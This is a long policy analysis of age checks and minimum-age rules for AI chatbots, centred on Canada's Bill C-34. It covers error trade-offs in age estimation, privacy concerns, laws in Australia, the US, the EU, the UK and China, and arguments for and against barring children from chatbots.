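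The check is right at least 90% of the time in both groups, but people over 16 outnumber the children by more than eleven to one, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. On a service for office workers where only 1% of users were under 16, about 85% of the people the same check flagged as under 16 would be older.

The company could move the cut-off. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two use equally invented rates.

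| Cut-off | Children caught | Children missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 75%, wrongly flags 1%) | 60,000 | 20,000 | 9,200 | 13% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 72,000 | 8,000 | 46,000 | 39% |
| Stricter (catches 97%, wrongly flags 12%) | 77,600 | 2,400 | 110,400 | 59% |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the stricter one catches another 5,600 children and wrongly flags another 64,400 people, or more than eleven for each extra child. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. The harm is fairly small if an adult only has to show a document or do without romantic role-play, but much larger if she loses her account and has no document to get it back.

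NIST's results show the same trade-off in real software. Hanaoka and colleagues estimated the effect of raising the cut-off from 22 to 28 for one algorithm from the firm Cognitec, with a legal limit of 18. The share of minors who would get through fell from 3.0% to 0.1%, while the share of adults who would face a further check rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. Changing the cut-off can't reduce both errors at once, though better software can.

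### Inferring age from conversations

Age inference suits chatbots unusually well because their users write so much. Someone who mentions a Grade 9 teacher, asks for help with fractions and is online at four in the afternoon on weekdays is probably a teenager. A company can train a model to recognise such patterns and keep updating its guess. The company doesn't have to ask users for anything, so adults may never notice the check.

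These patterns can also lead to wrong guesses. A teacher preparing lessons or a parent helping with homework may look like a student because they often mention Grade 9. A 15-year-old who writes well and asks about tax may look like an adult. The method works least well for new users, who have no history, so a child may have several worrying conversations before the model has enough information to estimate their age. It would probably also be worse than a face scan at telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, because a birthday does not change what someone writes about.

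A company that infers age from a user's conversations already holds the data, so it collects nothing new, but it has to analyse private conversations for a purpose the user may not expect. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada tells developers to delete personal information once they have an age result, but it exempts checks that analyse information a company already holds, which stays under the company's usual retention schedule. The messages used to infer an age may therefore stay on file, while a selfie used for an age check may be deleted within seconds.

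Inference might not meet Bill C-34's requirements for an age check, since the bill calls for age verification or age estimation. A company could still use inference to decide which users should get a safer version of its chatbot.

### Letting the phone or app store check

When people set up a phone, Apple or Google receives information about them, and a parent may enter a child's age. The phone or app store could then pass an age range to each app, so a chatbot company would learn only that a user is, for example, between 13 and 15. The family would give the information once, to a company that already has much of it.

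*Online harms bill isn't the last word on child social media safety* (Osman, 2026) reports that Meta has argued for having Apple and Google check the ages of social media users. Miller instead made the platforms responsible because "they are the ones doing business", though he called the matter an ongoing conversation. Checking age once per phone would expose less data than checking it in each app, though Meta has an obvious interest in leaving the job to Apple and Google.

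The age that an app receives is reliable only if the check behind it is. If a parent enters a false birth date, or a child sets up the phone alone, every app receives the same wrong age. A shared family tablet may give the mother's age when her ten-year-old is using it. A check in the app store also doesn't cover a chatbot that a child opens in a web browser, unless the browser passes on the age too.

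Ottawa is considering a public alternative, modelled on the European Union's "mini wallet". An official told reporters that nobody would have to use it.

### What do chatbot companies do now?

According to Geist's *Government Has a Choice*, Anthropic's terms require users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18, while OpenAI accepts users from 13 but requires a parent's consent until they turn 18.

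OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. The controls work only if the teenager uses the linked account and the parent knows the controls exist, and both conditions may fail for the teenagers who most need protection.

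In January 2026 the company began using age prediction, a form of age inference. It said the system uses the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and the age the user gave. If the system classifies someone as probably under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content such as sexual role-play. An adult misclassified as a minor can take a selfie to regain full access. Like the buffer, this approach applies a simple check to everyone and a more intrusive one to a minority.

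Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. They could still make things such as stories and videos with the characters. The company planned to identify these users with its own model and outside age-checking tools.

Neither company gave an error rate when it announced its system, so it's hard to say how well either works. The omission matters more at Character.AI, where an error can lock an adult out of the main product or let a child keep using it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a 1% error rate would affect millions of people. A useful disclosure would give the rates of both kinds of error by age, as the Australian table does, because a single accuracy figure can hide poor results among 15-year-olds.

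### How could a child get around the checks?

A child can get around a chatbot's age check, as on any other website, by asking an older sibling to take the selfie, borrowing an adult's account, or using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a country without the rule. A company can make this harder by repeating the check or looking for sudden changes in how someone writes, but both measures involve monitoring every user more closely.

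People can use some chatbots, including ChatGPT, without an account. The company then has no date of birth and little history, so it would have to check a visitor's age each time, require an account, or give every visitor a version suitable for children. The last option is the least intrusive, and most people with a quick question would hardly notice the difference.

A child may also reach the same model through another company's app, because developers pay for access to models and build them into tutoring services, games and companion apps. The developer deals with the user, and the company that made the model may see only requests with no ages attached. Geist points out that the same models also appear in search engines, office software and operating systems. A strict age check on ChatGPT's website would not stop children from using these other routes unless the rule covered them too.

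These checks don't work on models that run on a home computer. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and then use without an internet connection or an account. No company runs the conversation, so none can ask the user's age, interrupt a conversation about suicide or follow a regulator's order. The best of these models need more computing power than most families have, but smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop and can play a romantic partner reasonably well.

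Geist argues that a ban would push teenagers towards such models and towards offshore services with no safety staff. Some would surely go, though he doesn't estimate how many. Installing a model takes more effort than opening an app, and a nine-year-old is much less likely to manage it than a 16-year-old who can code. Offshore websites are probably the more serious problem, because using one takes no more skill than using ChatGPT.

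### The privacy objection

Civil liberties groups warn that keeping children out under Bill C-34 would in practice require adults to upload driver's licences, share banking information or scan their faces (LeBrun, 2026, *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*). Geist expects the problem to be worse for chatbots than for social media, because companies are adding AI to so many services that Canadians could end up proving their identity for much of what they do online.

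Age checks could also expose what people tell chatbots. An adult may ask about an abortion, a debt or a violent husband because the chatbot does not know her name. If the company also holds her licence, a breach could link her name to her questions. She may stop asking such questions even if no breach occurs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada warns that age checks may make people less willing to use a service even when no age limit applies to them.

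The digital rights group OpenMedia told the heritage committee on 17 November 2026 that MPs should drop the bill's age checks because privacy-respecting technology is at too early a stage. If MPs keep the checks, OpenMedia wants the law to allow only methods the Privacy Commissioner has approved, according to Schuler in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The current bill would let companies choose their own methods. Prior approval would give users more assurance than a company's promise, but it would cause some delay.

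### What does the Privacy Commissioner expect?

Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne launched his age assurance guidance on 4 May 2026 after a public consultation (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada launches new age assurance guidance to support organizations*, 2026). He accepts that age checks can be legitimate but doesn't want them to become the normal condition for using the internet.

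Under the guidance, a company that wants to keep children out should be able to point to a legal requirement or a potential harm specific to children. If it wants to adapt its service for them, it should first consider whether another measure would work, including giving every user the same protection. The guidance's examples of services that could harm children include those that encourage users to reveal sensitive information about themselves. Companion chatbots fit that description well, but not every chatbot does, such as one that only answers algebra questions.

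A company should match its method of checking age to the risk. A face scan or government document may be appropriate where the law requires a check or the harm would be significant, but for a smaller risk the company should accept a less certain method that collects less data. It should offer a choice of methods where possible, and it must provide a way to appeal, so that a 17-year-old wrongly estimated to be 14 by a face scan can prove her age another way.

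The guidance also recommends leaving risky features off until users prove they are old enough. A chatbot company could let everyone ask about homework and check age only when someone tries to start a sexual role-play. Most adults would never have to prove their age. This works for limits on features, but not for a minimum age on the whole service, which would require checking users' ages before they could use the chatbot at all.

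### Can a check reveal only an age band?

The simplest partial answer to the privacy objection is to delete the selfie or document as soon as the system has a result. Bill C-34 would require this, as would the commissioner's guidance, which tells companies not to keep the data even as evidence for a future investigation. Users can't see whether a company has deleted their data, so the guidance also recommends independent audits.

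Deletion has to cover any data the system creates while estimating age. In 2020, Canadian privacy regulators reported on the shopping-centre company Cadillac Fairview, whose cameras had estimated shoppers' age and gender. The software had turned each face into a set of numbers that could identify the person. The regulators found no sign that the company had used the numbers for anything else, but concluded that shoppers would not have expected them to exist. A system that estimates chatbot users' ages from their faces could also create identifying data that users don't expect.

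Keeping the data on the user's phone protects it better, because the company never receives it. Two firms in the Australian trial estimated ages this way. The phone sends only the answer, such as "16 or over".

The strongest option separates the person who checks the age from the company that needs to know it:

1. A trusted organisation checks the user's age once, perhaps from a passport.
2. It puts a digital credential in a wallet app on her phone.
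3. When a chatbot asks, the app proves only that she is over 16, without giving her name or date of birth.
4. The organisation that issued the credential does not learn which chatbot asked.

The commissioner's office calls this "double anonymity". It strongly encourages the approach but does not require it, and cites demonstrations by French, Spanish and European Union authorities as proof that it is possible. The system must not contact the issuer at each use to check that the credential is still valid, since that could reveal which sites the user had visited.

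Double anonymity addresses the worry that a company will connect a user's identity with her conversations. It doesn't help people who lack a document for the first step or a phone of their own. It can also make cheating harder to catch, because a system that can't tell users apart may not detect that one adult's credential is unlocking chatbots for a whole class. Designers can limit this, for instance by requiring a fingerprint or face scan to open the wallet, but an older brother can still unlock it and hand a child the phone.

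## What have other countries done about children and chatbots?

As of December 2026, no country appears to enforce a minimum age for general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Michael Geist wrote in May that such a ban had not been tested anywhere. Other governments have set age limits for social media, restricted what chatbots may do with minors, or placed general safety duties on companies. Most of the measured results come from Australia's age limit for social media. Three months after it began, most children with accounts had got past it.

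| Rule | Services covered | Age | Who must check it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: social media minimum age | Social media, not chatbots | 16 | Platforms | A$49.5 million | In force since December 2025 |
| Australia: codes on age-restricted material | Chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material, among others | 18 | Companies | A$49.5 million | In force since March 2026 |
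| Italy: AI law | AI in general | Parental consent under 14 | Not specified | None in the clause itself | In force since October 2025 |
| China: measures on human-like AI | Chatbots for sustained emotional interaction | 18 for virtual partners and relatives | Companies | Up to suspension of the service | In force since July 2026 |
| United States: GUARD Act | Companion chatbots; age checks for other chatbots too | 18 | Companies | US$100,000 per violation | Proposed |
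| California: SB 243 | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship | 18 | Nobody; duties apply if the company knows | US$1,000 per violation or actual damages, if greater | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: 2026 chatbot law | Most chatbots | 18 | Companies | US$25,000 per violation | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom: Online Safety Act | Some chatbots | 18 for pornography and some other material | Companies | £18 million or 10% of global revenue | In force |
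| European Union: AI Act | All chatbots | None | Nobody | €35 million or 7% of global revenue | Relevant parts in force |

### Has anyone set a minimum age for chatbots?

Italy has come closest to an age limit on chatbots. Its AI law of September 2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. This clause covers general chatbots, but a child whose parent agrees can use any of them. It doesn't specify how a company should check the child's age or confirm that the consenting adult is the parent.

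Italy's data protection authority had already acted against two chatbots under privacy law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check ages. OpenAI withdrew the service and restored it about four weeks later, requiring users only to declare that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. In 2025 the authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly for lacking age checks. These cases show that a privacy regulator can influence children's access, much as Evan Solomon suggested in October 2025.

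In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots, which it defines as those designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, romance or therapy. A teenager could probably keep using a general assistant for homework. Companies would have to verify the age of every account holder, including adults who use only general chatbots, and could not rely on a typed date of birth.

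The European Parliament voted in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament can't introduce EU legislation itself.

China has set an age limit only for certain companion chatbots, an option that Marc Miller did not address in June. Its measures on human-like AI, which took effect in July 2026, forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. The measures exclude tools such as study assistants and customer service bots, provided they don't involve sustained emotional interaction.

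### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, says the law covers ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. The law applies to services that let users interact with one another, so it does not cover a chatbot that only talks to its user.

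Platforms in Australia had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). In the first year, Meta alone removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. Many had several accounts, some of them unused, and a child who lost one could keep another or open a new one.

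Accounts of the ban often mention that about 70% of children stayed on the platforms. That figure comes from eSafety's survey of 898 parents in January and early February 2026, and covers only children who had accounts before the law. Among parents whose child had an account on a given platform before the law, 69.4% said the child still had one on Snapchat, 69.3% on TikTok, 69.1% on Instagram, 63.6% on Facebook and 48.5% on YouTube. Among all the children in the survey, including those who had never had an account, the share with at least one fell from 49.7% to 31.3%.

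The newest official survey asked children themselves. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect with their answers in March and April 2026:

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
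| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

Children reported a smaller drop in account ownership than parents had. The two surveys covered different families and slightly different ages, which may explain some of the gap, but some parents may also not know which accounts their children have kept. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

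A later study found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months into the ban, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*. This doesn't show that use rebounded from 81.5%, because the later study left out ten- and eleven-year-olds, who use social media less.

### Why did so many children keep their accounts?

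Children who still had an account most often told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Some said their account listed an age of 16 or above (37.1%) or that an age check had got their age wrong (18.2%). Only 7.4% had used a VPN, and 10.9% had help from a parent. Children could give more than one reason.

The poor accuracy of face estimation near age 16 therefore explains only part of the result. eSafety found that some platforms also made their checks easier to beat by letting children repeat the same check until they passed. A company can fix that fairly cheaply, but it has less reason to if it expects any fine to be years away.

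Australia has been slow to enforce its social media ban for children. In March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, was investigating five platforms and hoped to decide on enforcement action in some cases by the middle of the year. In October the commissioner was still preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million (Xinhua, 2026, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*). In August a Senate committee supported higher penalties and wider powers for the regulator (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). Opponents have challenged the ban in the country's highest court, which heard their challenges in November (ABC News, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for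 children*).

### Did children move to chatbots?

The survey found no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is only weak evidence against the fear that a social media ban will lead lonely teenagers to use Character.AI instead, because so few children had left social media.

About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not three months later. Most of them kept using the platforms without an account. Only 3% of the whole sample, or roughly 24 children, had lost their accounts and had not used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. If half of those 24 had started confiding in a chatbot every night, the average for all 803 children would hardly have changed.

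The increases in messaging and gaming are a little more suggestive of an effect. But nearly all Australian children came under the law at once, so the survey has no comparison group, and the children might have messaged more anyway as they got older. eSafety plans further surveys until late 2027, which should be more informative if the platforms start removing more children's accounts.

### Would an age limit for chatbots go the same way?

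The clearest lesson for Canada is that passing an age limit does not make companies ask users how old they are, and a duty to take "reasonable steps" leaves room for dispute over what companies must do. Both problems would also apply to an age limit for chatbots. The number of closed accounts would be a poor measure of success, since children can use ChatGPT without an account, as many Australian children now do with YouTube.

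Children use chatbots and social media for different reasons, though. Much of the appeal of social media is that friends are there, so a ban could become easier to live with as more of them leave. There are small signs of this in Australia, where the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A chatbot is just as useful to a child whose friends have all stopped using it. Friends leaving would therefore do less to make an age limit on chatbots easier to accept, but a child who obeyed the limit would also lose less contact with other people.

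Given Australia's results, it would be unwise to assume that most under-16s would stop using chatbots within months of a ban, but the results don't show which limit would be easier to enforce.

### California's law and the bill its governor vetoed

California restricted companion chatbots instead of setting a minimum age for using them. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

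All companies under the law must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish it. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

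The weak point of SB 243 is its condition about knowledge. The law does not require age checks, so a company that never asks a user's age may owe a fourteen-year-old little more than it owes an adult. A reminder every three hours is also a mild measure for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours each night. The law lets people harmed by a violation sue, while Bill C-34's chatbot duties do not depend on such lawsuits. Companies don't have to start reporting to the state on their crisis referrals until July 2027, so there is little information yet on whether the law works.

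In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Newsom said he shared the bill's aim but feared that such broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to a ban on minors using these products.

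He had a point, because no developer can honestly promise that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply. A company held to that standard might well have excluded children altogether. Supporters could answer that a company shouldn't offer children a companion it can't make safe for them. Either way, the bill could have worked as an age limit, as some design rules under Bill C-34 might.

Newsom signed another chatbot law in September 2026. It requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and to submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The assessments resemble the digital safety plans in Bill C-34. Independent audits may be more useful than either, since a company has a reason to judge its own chatbot leniently.

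### New York's list of banned features

Since 5 November 2025, a New York law has required notifications and safeguards for AI companions. In 2026 the state adopted a new law that goes much further. It passed the state Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

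The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the term "AI companions" but covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer service, research and technical tools that can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT is covered because it can talk about anything.

The law lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the user, or discourage them from seeking help from adults. It also may not promote self-harm or disordered eating, or describe sexually explicit conduct. This last ban covers the written role-play that Bill C-34's pornography rule would miss. The list also includes sycophancy, which Bill C-34 does not mention.

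Some of the other items could make chatbots worse at helping with schoolwork. A chatbot must not present anything as its personal opinion, so "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be a breach. It also must not imply a professional relationship with the user, which is awkward for a tutor. It can't use what a child said about her health in an earlier session, even if she only mentioned that she is dyslexic and needs shorter sentences. The law does not define flattery, and a nervous pupil may find a chatbot that follows these rules rather cold.

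The rules on age checks are more promising. A company may offer the listed features only to users it has verified are adults. Everyone else gets the restricted version, so an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to prove their age. A company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of age assurance, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must also delete the data immediately after the check. This is close to what Canada's privacy commissioner recommends.

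Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to US$25,000 per violation. The law doesn't define a single violation, which matters a great deal to a company with a million young users. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would deprive minors of educational technology and that the state should first see how its earlier law worked. The council also opposed a private right to sue, which is not in the final text. Its objection about education has some merit because the list is worded broadly, but the law does not bar anyone from using a chatbot.

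### Australia's codes for chatbots

Australia regulates chatbots separately from its social media law, through codes that industry bodies draft and eSafety registers. The codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies to keep under-18s from sexually explicit material and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They apply to companion chatbots that can generate such material, and companies must check a user's age before allowing access to it. *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots* (Stan, 2026) describes Canada's bill as going further than Australia because it regulates chatbots, which is right about Australia's social media law but leaves out these codes.

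A company can comply by blocking the material for everyone, and then it may not need to check ages. The codes are narrower than New York's law because they concern what a chatbot produces, so a companion that avoided sex and self-harm could still tell a fifteen-year-old that it loved her and would be sad if she left.

### General duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum age for chatbots. Since August 2026 it has required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot designed to make a lonely child dependent on it might be prohibited. Proving that would require evidence of both its effect on the child's behaviour and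 the likely harm, and researchers have struggled to produce evidence of this kind. Violating the prohibition carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, compared with up to €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose that a chatbot is AI.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act imposes broader duties to protect children, including strict age checks for pornography, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts. It covers chatbots that search the web and apps where users share characters they have made. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user, without searching the web, may fall outside the Act unless it produces pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, and in March it opened a consultation that also asked about restricting children's use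 of them. Bill C-34 would avoid the British gap by defining chatbots as a separate category.

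## Should children be kept off chatbots, or should chatbots be made safer for them?

The case for a minimum age is strongest for companion chatbots and weakest for general assistants, which many children use for schoolwork. Several of the usual arguments for an age limit justify only some form of chatbot regulation, which Bill C-34 would provide without setting a minimum age. In May 2026, about seven in ten Canadian adults told a pollster they would ban under-16s from chatbots, but most of the doctors, researchers and campaigners in the debate have asked for safer products instead.

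A 14-year-old girl might use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for homework and also tell it, late at night, how lonely she is. A rule that stops those conversations may also stop the homework help.

### The case for a minimum age

The argument starts from the claim that chatbots harm children more easily than adults. The Canadian Press reported in November 2026 that Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), calls social media and chatbots a massive, unregulated experiment on children's brains. Her examples include relentless online bullying and sexual trafficking, so her experience is more relevant to the internet as a whole than to chatbots.

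Three American researchers, Moore, Lin and Ong (2026), said that everyone harmed by AI companions in their study was an adult, and urged that any rules protect people of all ages. This gives Canadian policymakers a reason to look beyond children, because it shows that turning 18 doesn't make someone safe. It doesn't show that children face less risk. Younger children are probably more vulnerable, though the direct evidence on chatbots is thin and doesn't point to a particular age.

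Supporters also argue that companies have protected children only when forced to. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chats for minors a year after Megan Garcia sued it. One witness told the heritage committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed", according to MediaPolicy.ca. Even Geist, who opposes an age limit, considers voluntary commitments insufficient. He points to Anthropic's retreat from the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules.

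The premise that companies act only under pressure has good support, but it isn't an argument for a ban in particular, because Parliament can also apply pressure through compulsory safety duties and fines. OpenAI responded to the Raine case by changing ChatGPT for teenagers rather than excluding them.

Parents are poorly placed to fill the gap. The girl's mother can see that she is on her phone at midnight, but not what the chatbot is telling her. The Canadian Medical Association argues in *Keep Our Kids Safe Online* (2026), a campaign page for Bill C-34, that parents "should not have to manage these risks alone".

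The Justice Centre replies that a ban displaces parental authority. Its objection is to a social media ban, but it applies at least as well to chatbots, because a parent may reasonably want a child to have a chatbot's help with homework. Parents can't supervise children's conversations with chatbots, and a minimum age wouldn't help them do so. It might make supervision harder for children who ignore the limit, because they would have a new reason to hide what they are doing. After Australia's social media ban, more children there used social media without their parents' knowledge.

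Another argument is that a clear rule is easier to enforce than a design standard. A regulator can establish fairly quickly whether a 14-year-old has an account. It might have to read months of her messages to show that a chatbot used "manipulative engagement techniques" on her, and then argue about what "manipulative" means.

Britain's experience gives this argument some support. At a House of Lords hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair noted that Ofcom, the British regulator, had recently reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the act's duties to protect them took effect. Those duties mainly cover social media and search engines, and nine months is a short time, but the result is a reason to doubt that a general duty would make chatbots safe quickly.

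Australia's results should worry supporters of a minimum age just as much, since most children with accounts kept them. Design rules can also be clear, although the argument compares a clear age limit with a vague design duty. "No romantic role-play for users under 18" is about as easy to test as "no users under 16", and New York has passed a list of such rules. An age limit may make it easier to prove that a company broke the law, but that doesn't mean fewer children would be harmed.

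The remaining argument is that waiting for proof would repeat the long delay over social media. Sara Austin, founder of the advocacy group Children First Canada, told reporters that advocates had "mountains of evidence" and asked the government to stop using studies as a delaying tactic (CP24, 2026). She told a parliamentary committee that "every day of delay costs children something they cannot get back," CJME reported. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University adds that Canada is the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor a law on online harms, a comparison that presumably counts state laws for the United States.

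Austin was asking for an online safety bill, not an age limit on chatbots, and "mountains of evidence" describes the research on social media better than the research on chatbots. Her argument is a strong case against doing nothing but a weaker case for a ban, because safety duties would also end the delay. A ban could also slow the research, because fewer teenagers would use chatbots openly and be able to take part in studies.

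### The case against a minimum age

Opponents say Parliament would struggle to define what it was banning. Geist notes that "AI chatbot" is not an established legal category the way "social media platform" was when the government drafted the Online Harms Act. A narrow definition would miss chatbot models built into other companies' apps, while a broad one might cover search engines and office software.

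This objection is somewhat weaker than when he wrote it, because Bill C-34 and New York's law both contain workable definitions, and safety duties need a definition too. But mistakes in the definition would matter more under a ban. A safety duty that accidentally covered a word processor would require Microsoft to write a plan, while a ban with the same mistake could cause a Grade 9 student to lose the program she writes her essays in.

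A minimum age would also require everyone to prove their age. The American law professor Eric Goldman calls this approach "segregate-and-suppress", because a company has to sort all its users to exclude some of them. Geist (2026) warned in testimony about the bill's social media checks (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*) that many age-checking firms are foreign and that nothing in the bill would keep Canadians' documents and face scans in Canada. The same would apply to chatbots if Parliament extended those checks to them.

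Supporters can reply that safer design needs age checks as well. Geist himself wants chatbots to treat 10-year-olds and 16-year-olds differently, which a company can't do without some idea of each user's age. But with safer design, a company can give everyone a cautious version and check only those who want more. If the law bars under-16s from the service altogether, the company has to check everyone, and an adult mistaken for a child loses access. The privacy objection is therefore strong against an age limit on general assistants, but much weaker against one on companion apps, which fewer adults use and almost nobody needs.

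Keeping children off chatbots would also deprive them of benefits. Teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork far more than for emotional support, and some children with disabilities or little English may depend on them. Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, says in National Magazine that learning to use social media responsibly is a critical part of technological literacy, and that this is hard to teach teenagers who are denied access until 16. According to Schuler, the digital rights group OpenMedia told the heritage committee that when Australian teenagers turn 16, their daily social media use jumps above its level before the ban. That would fit Karanicolas's argument, though older teenagers might use social media more anyway.

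Schools could make up for some of the educational benefit lost under an age limit by offering their own chatbots. Bill C-34's definition covers only systems available to the public, so an age limit that used the same definition would probably not apply to a closed school system. It is also uncertain how much chatbots help children learn, rather than finish their homework faster. Even so, the educational argument for allowing access is a good one for general assistants, though it does not extend to chatbots that simulate a romantic partner.

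The claim that banned teenagers would move to less safe tools is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured how many would move and how many would stop using chatbots. Geist notes that the big companies have reputations to protect and systems that direct suicidal users to help. But the best-known lawsuits concern ChatGPT and Character.AI, so the mainstream products are not clearly safe for children.

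More likely, many children would lie about their age and stay on the same service. The girl could change her birth year and keep using ChatGPT registered as an adult, with fewer protections than she has now. Companies can reduce this by inferring age from conversations, but any child they miss would be worse off than under a rule that let her give her real age.

Finally, an age limit would not fix chatbots' faults for anyone above the limit. A model that agrees with a despairing 15-year-old will also agree with a despairing 16-year-old, and several of the people whose families have sued OpenAI were adults. This is a decisive argument against relying on a ban alone, but Parliament could impose both an age limit and safety duties, as Bill C-34 would for social media. Even then, a company that has officially excluded children may see less need to make its product safe for those who get in.

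Much of the disagreement depends on whether companies can make chatbots reliably safe in long conversations. A version made for teenagers may protect them less than their parents expect if its safeguards keep failing after hundreds of messages, whatever developers try. If the safeguards keep working, a ban would take away teenagers' homework help for little benefit. OpenAI has reported large improvements on its own tests, but nobody outside the company has shown how the current safeguards perform with real teenagers over months.

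### Four middle positions

**Age-appropriate design** means making a chatbot behave differently for users of different ages. Geist thinks it suits chatbots better than social media, because a chatbot responds to the user's prompts while a social media feed pushes posts at the user. For example, a company's chatbot could give a 10-year-old short factual answers and refuse all role-play, but give a 16-year-old frank information about sex and mental health while still refusing to play a romantic partner. Geist wants regulators to require such designs and audit them. Bill C-34 could lead to something similar through the Commission's regulations.

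The weakness of requiring safer chatbots is that companies may make them refuse too much. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that online platforms will suppress lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. A company would see a chatbot's refusal to discuss sexuality with a gay 15-year-old as cautious, but the refusal could harm him. Schuler reports that OpenMedia asked MPs to make companies assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, which would at least make them consider this risk.

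**A ban on companion chatbots only** would keep children away from the products with the worst alleged harms and the fewest benefits. Its reach would depend on how the law defines a companion chatbot. If the law covers products that companies design as companions, as the American GUARD Act would, it would apply to Character.AI but probably not ChatGPT. Bill C-34's definition covers any chatbot that could simulate a relationship, so a ban based on it would bar children from nearly every general assistant. Parliament therefore couldn't create a companion-only ban just by adding a minimum age to the bill's existing definition.

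Italy requires parental consent for under-14s, and OpenAI's terms require it for teenagers. Requiring consent lets families decide, which answers the Justice Centre's objection, but it doesn't make the chatbot safer. It also works worst for children with difficult homes. A teenager who wants to ask about a violent father, or about being gay in a family that would object, may be unable to ask for permission. Parents could instead consent to particular features, such as homework help without memory or voice, but they would need to understand what each feature does.

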